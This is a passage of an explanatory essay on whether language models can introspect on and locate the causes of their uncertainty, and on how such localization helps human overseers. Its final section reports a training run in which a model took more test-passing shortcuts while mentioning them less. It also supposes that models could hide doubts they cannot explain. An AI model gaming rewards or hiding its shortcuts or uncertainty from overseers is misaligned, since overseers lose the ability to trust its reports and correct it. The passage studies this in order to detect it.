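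This test is more natural than injection and bears more directly on uncertainty. However, it covers only models available by early 2025, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to behave, although this ability does not carry over easily between models and tasks. Both findings can be right, because a model might predict its behaviour by working out internally how it would respond, which does not require it to report the probability of a given sentence.

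### Introspection or a sense that something is odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation. In second-order computation, the model represents something about its own representations, such as that one of them is abnormal. An accurate report is not enough, because a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state became unusually large and often be right without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

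Singh and colleagues found that some earlier experiments did not establish even privileged access. In one type, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states and then ask the model to predict the group of a new sentence. When they trained simple classifiers only on the input embeddings, Singh and colleagues found that these predicted the group as well as the model did, or better. The model could therefore have relied on the content of the sentences, just as it can choose a clarifying question from the text alone.

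Injection experiments require privileged access, since the text is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues suspected that models merely notice something unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of the trials with a real injection. In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B could also choose "prompt manipulation". After a real injection, it chose "injection" in 40.2% of trials and "prompt manipulation" in 37.6%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports need not reflect awareness of an injection in particular, but not that models lack introspection.

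Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, provided the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They argue that their task meets the first three by design. For the fourth, metacognitive representation, they cite the finding that information about location does not produce a report when the gate heads have their undisturbed values. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar arrangement, in which early signals of an injection suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer no.

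The gate heads are good evidence that the report is more than a direct translation of the disturbance into a label, but weaker evidence of second-order computation. A burglar alarm may have one circuit that controls whether it sounds and another that shows which door is open. Swapping signals between the circuits would give results much like those in the table, even though the alarm does not represent anything about its own states.

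For localization, what the mechanism responds to matters more than whether it counts as introspection. Even a simple mechanism would be useful if it responded to uncertainty and identified the right phrase. A mechanism that responds to anything unusual, such as a familiarity signal, would often miss an ordinary phrase that causes uncertainty, such as "President Bush".

### Replacing the injected vector with natural uncertainty

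None of these experiments asked a model to locate uncertainty that arose from what it had learned. Zou and colleagues' task could be adapted for this, but if the uncertainty came from an ambiguous word in the list, any careful reader could identify it from the text alone. The test therefore has to keep the text the same while changing the source of the uncertainty.

One way to do this is to train two copies of a model on short biographies of invented people, as Pham and colleagues did with conflicting facts:

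1. The experimenter gives both copies two biographies of each of ten people. In copy A, the biographies of the fourth person name different universities. In copy B, those of the seventh person do. All the other pairs agree, so each person appears equally often.
2. Each copy answers questions about every person's university many times. The entropy should be close to 1 bit for the person with conflicting biographies and close to zero for the others.
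3. Both copies receive the same prompt, which lists the ten names and asks whose university the model is unsure of. They can also answer "none", and only the first token counts.
4. The experimenter repeats the test with many groups of people and with groups that have no conflicts.

Suppose, with invented figures, that copy A names the fourth person in 60% of trials and copy B does so in 15%. The difference would show that the report depends on what copy A has learned, because both copies read the same prompt.

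The test could fail even for a model that locates injected vectors perfectly. An injection puts a strong signal at the name, but Pham and colleagues' results suggest that a conflict between two universities may not arise until the model recalls where the person studied. The question should therefore come before the list, so that the model can recall each person's university as it reads the names.

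If a copy did name the right person, patching could show whether it used its gate heads, which help a model report an injected vector. The experimenter would replace these heads' outputs with those from a list without conflicts. If the answer changed to "none", the heads would also help the model report natural uncertainty. If the answer stayed the same, the model would be using another mechanism, and its score on the injection task would be poor evidence of whether it can name the words that make it unsure.

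## Does knowing the location help people oversee a model?

The right response to an uncertain answer depends on what makes the model unsure. Suppose a home insurer uses a model to read a 20-sentence claim file and recommend whether to pay for water damage. A claims handler makes the final decision. The policy pays only if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of noticing it, and this customer reported it on 20 May.

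| What makes the model unsure | What the handler can do |
|---|---|
| "I first saw damp on 03/05" may mean 3 May or 5 March. | Ask the customer and correct the phrase |
| The customer's letter and the plumber's report give different dates. | Check the plumber's records |
| The file gives no date. | Ask the customer to supply one |
| The date is clear, but the model interprets a legal term in the policy inconsistently. | Send the case to an expert |

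With only one score for the whole recommendation, the handler would have to reread all 20 sentences. Sun and colleagues cite research that found a similar need among professional fact-checkers, who want to see the conflicts behind a verdict so they can decide what to verify next. But a location helps only if it is correct and people act on it sensibly.

### Uncertainty at different levels of detail

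In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how people use uncertainty displays with different levels of detail. They gave eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions to 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a university degree and none with a medical job. GPT-4o mini had answered the questions in advance and got four right. Participants could follow links in the model's response or search the web before deciding.

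Each participant saw one of four versions, with 48 people per version. One had no uncertainty information. Another had a bar showing the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole response. The version for reasoning steps had a diagram connecting the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The version for words shaded the background of each word a darker red the less probable its tokens were.

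| | No uncertainty | Whole response | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy or how long they took. The scores for the whole response and for reasoning steps made people less confident in their own answers, while the word scores made them agree with the AI more often.

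That extra agreement did not depend on whether the AI was right. With word scores, people agreed with 88.6% of its correct answers and 57.3% of its wrong ones, compared with 82.7% and 51.7% without uncertainty information. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the two increases almost cancel out. The expected accuracy is

½ × 0.827 + ½ × (1 − 0.517) = 0.655 without word scores,

½ × 0.886 + ½ × (1 − 0.573) ≈ 0.657 with them.

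If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same increases would have raised accuracy by almost 5 points. But the gain would have come from people accepting more of a reliable AI's answers, not from catching more errors.

The diagram of reasoning steps reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people without uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. They still directed their searches reasonably well, searching about twice as often when the AI was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%), but their answers were no more accurate.

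These effects are uncertain. The study compared three displays with the baseline on about ten measures, so one or two differences could easily reach significance by chance. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities and the others from the model's own statements, and only the diagram set out arguments for and against the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues chose methods typical of each level and did not correct the scores for overconfidence, so their results show how people respond to typical displays. People may respond differently to accurate ones.

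All three displays describe the answer rather than the question. A participant who learns that a medical claim is uncertain still has to find out whether it is true, and one who reported careful web searches and high confidence got only half of the questions right. A user who sees "Bush" highlighted in their own question, however, already knows which president they meant. Highlights in the input may therefore help more than this study suggests, at least when the reader wrote the input. The claims handler did not write the customer's letter, so they are in a position closer to that of the participants. The drop in outside checking could easily occur with highlights in the input too, since a highlighted phrase can also look like the result of a completed check.

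### A language model in the role of the user

Lee and colleagues tested feedback about the input by having GPT-4, rather than human users, revise ambiguous questions. ShaQ's scores for individual phrases worked slightly better than a single semantic entropy score. They reduced entropy by 0.039 compared with 0.033, with about one fewer word changed per question.

With only about 33 questions, the difference in entropy is too small to mean much. If the answers to one question went from an even split to full agreement, the average would fall by 1/33 ≈ 0.030 bits, or 0.021 nats. Either figure is several times the 0.006 gap between the methods. ShaQ also led on five other selections of questions, by 0.0007 to 0.023, but these results are not independent. For example, two of the selections appear to contain 21 questions each and together make up the 33, so they would share nine.

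Differences between the prompts could also explain the difference in editing. Only the prompt with ShaQ's scores included the words "minimal clarification" and an instruction for GPT-4 to prefer edits near the highest-scoring phrases. This wording could have led GPT-4 to change fewer words even if the wrong phrases had received the highest scores.

The simulation also gave GPT-4 no intended meaning to express. GPT-4 could lower the entropy of the Bush question by writing "George W. Bush", but a real user who meant his father would then get a confident answer to the wrong question. A better simulation would give the simulated user one of the readings that AmbigQA's annotators wrote down, hide it from the localization method, and measure how often the final answer fits that reading. This would test whether the feedback helps users get the answer they want, which a fall in entropy does not show.

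### Ambiguous phrases in medical conversations

Lee and colleagues also ran ShaQ on staged interviews in which medical professionals play both doctor and patient. ShaQ received only the conversation up to each statement and highlighted phrases that could cause a misunderstanding. In one interview, the doctor is told that the phlegm is "pretty dark", which could mean that it contains pus or blood, and then asks about blood. In another, a child's fever might have started yesterday or only been noticed then, and the next reply is that the child had been feverish for several days. ShaQ also highlighted phrases from doctors, such as "anybody in the home", which might or might not include recent visitors.

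These selected cases illustrate how an overseer could use localization during a conversation, but they do not measure its accuracy. A doctor might routinely ask about blood in phlegm. A fairer test would compare how often doctors ask follow-up questions about highlighted phrases with how often they ask them about similar phrases that are not highlighted.

The scores in these cases also mean something different from ShaQ's usual scores. Most of the statements are not questions, so the answering model rewrites each one to fit a given reading. Two different readings then produce two different rewrites almost automatically, which gives an entropy of about 1 bit. The score mainly reflects how many readings the system generated and does not show whether a model making a diagnosis would be unsure because of the phrase.

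### What human ratings of explanations measure

An explanation in words could give an overseer more context than a highlight. Sun and colleagues asked 12 people to rank three explanations of a model's uncertainty for each of 40 fact-checking claims. The raters first saw the evidence, the model's verdict and a numerical certainty. One explanation came from a plain prompt, and the other two came from versions of CLUE, which gives the model pairs of agreeing or conflicting phrases.

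Two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random rankings would put a CLUE explanation first about 67% of the time. Raters ranked one first for helpfulness 73% of the time, and the plain explanation 28%. Each rater judged 10 claims, for 120 rankings in total, so the standard error is about 4 points. On overall quality, a CLUE explanation ranked first 68% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

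The average helpfulness ranks also differed only slightly, at 1.87 and 1.89 for the two CLUE versions and 2.03 for the plain prompt, where 1 is best and 3 is worst. Agreement between raters on helpfulness was only 0.003 to 0.079, where 1 means identical rankings. The ratings therefore suggest at most a slight preference for CLUE.

Even a strong preference would not show that the explanations were faithful, because raters could compare an explanation with the claim and the evidence but not with the process that produced the verdict. Suppose an explanation of the model's uncertainty about "Vitamin D prevents colds" contrasts "fewer colds" in one passage with "no difference" in the other. This would help a reader judge the claim. But if the model stays just as unsure when an experimenter changes "no difference" to "fewer colds", and becomes certain only when the experimenter changes "prevents"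 to "reduces the risk of", then the explanation describes a real conflict in the evidence but not the cause of the model's uncertainty.

The version of CLUE that also steers the model's attention had the highest faithfulness scores, but the version without steering ranked slightly better on average for overall quality (1.91 compared with 1.93). Sun and colleagues call this a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, and suggest that steering may keep the model close to the supplied phrases even when these are fragments that read badly. This explanation is reasonable, but the difference in rank is too small to establish a trade-off. Sun and colleagues did not test whether either version helps people detect errors or decide when to trust the model.

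### When the location is wrong

A wrong location can be worse than none. In the insurance example, suppose the ambiguous date "03/05" is in sentence 14. If it means 3 May, the customer reported the damage after 17 days, and if it means 5 March, after 76 days. The model therefore recommends payment in half of its answers and refusal in the other half. But the localization method highlights a phrase in sentence 3, which says that the water "came in from next door". The phrase looks important and could mean the next room or the neighbour's flat, but the policy treats both the same way, so it causes no uncertainty.

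The handler phones the customer, learns that the water came from the neighbour's flat, corrects sentence 3 and approves the claim. The file now records a careful check, but nobody has looked closely at sentence 14. If the customer meant 5 March, the insurer has paid a claim that the policy excludes. Without the highlight, the handler might have read the whole file and noticed the date.

How accurate a highlight must be depends on what people do after following it. Let r be the chance that a handler finds the real cause unaided, q the chance that the highlight is right, and s the share of handlers who stop after checking the highlighted sentence. Assume that handlers always recognize the cause when the highlight is right, and that those who read on do so as carefully as they would have without it. The chance of finding the cause is then

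q + (1 − q)(1 − s)r,

which is greater than r when

q > rs / (1 − r + rs).

If handlers find 80% of causes unaided and all of them stop at the highlight, the highlight must be right more than 80% of the time to improve on unaided reading. If half of them stop, it must be right more than 67% of the time. If none of them stop, even an occasionally correct highlight helps. This calculation leaves out the time a highlight saves, which could justify somewhat lower accuracy when mistakes do little harm.

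Neither q nor s is known for current methods, and Lee and colleagues warn that incorrect localization could mislead users in sensitive settings. Participants in the medical study did less outside checking, which suggests that some people would stop early. A trial could measure q and s by giving handlers files with a planted ambiguity and a correct highlight, a plausible but wrong one, or none. It would record how often they found the planted phrase and how long they took.

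A handler can often detect a wrong location by running the model again on the corrected file. In the example, correcting sentence 3 would leave the answers evenly split and the entropy at 1 bit, which would show that the main cause was elsewhere. But this check works only if the model is uncertain to begin with. If it always reads "03/05" as 3 May, its entropy is zero and the method has no uncertainty to locate, even though the customer may have meant March. So a handler can't assume that a file without highlights is clear.

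### Training pressure on reports

A developer who wants a model to report the causes of its uncertainty might reward reports that readers find clear and convincing, but Google's experience with models' written reasoning suggests this is risky. Models sometimes learn shortcuts during training, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, and may mention the shortcut in their reasoning.

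Google published evidence about this in October 2026 in its account of safety work on Gemini 4 Argon (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*; Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

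If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

Rewarding tidy reports of uncertainty might have a similar effect, although this is an inference, not an experimental finding. Suppose raters give high scores when the model names one ambiguous phrase and low scores when it reports that its answers vary for no clear reason. The model could then score higher by naming any phrase that looks ambiguous, such as "next door", and omitting doubts it can't explain neatly. Its answers would vary as much as before, but overseers would no longer hear about the cases that are hardest to explain.

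In Google's run, the model could gain both from the shortcut and from not mentioning it, but a model gains from concealing its uncertainty only if the reward favours confident or tidy reports. Whether a model conceals its uncertainty would therefore depend largely on whether developers reward reports for how they read or for how well they predict the effect of a clarification.

Developers could check for the problem with a test that is not used in training. They would take a fixed set of questions on which the model's answers vary widely, and count how often the model either reports no uncertainty or names a phrase that can be clarified without changing the entropy of its answers. If this happens more often while readers rate the reports more highly, the training is making the reports more convincing but less accurate.
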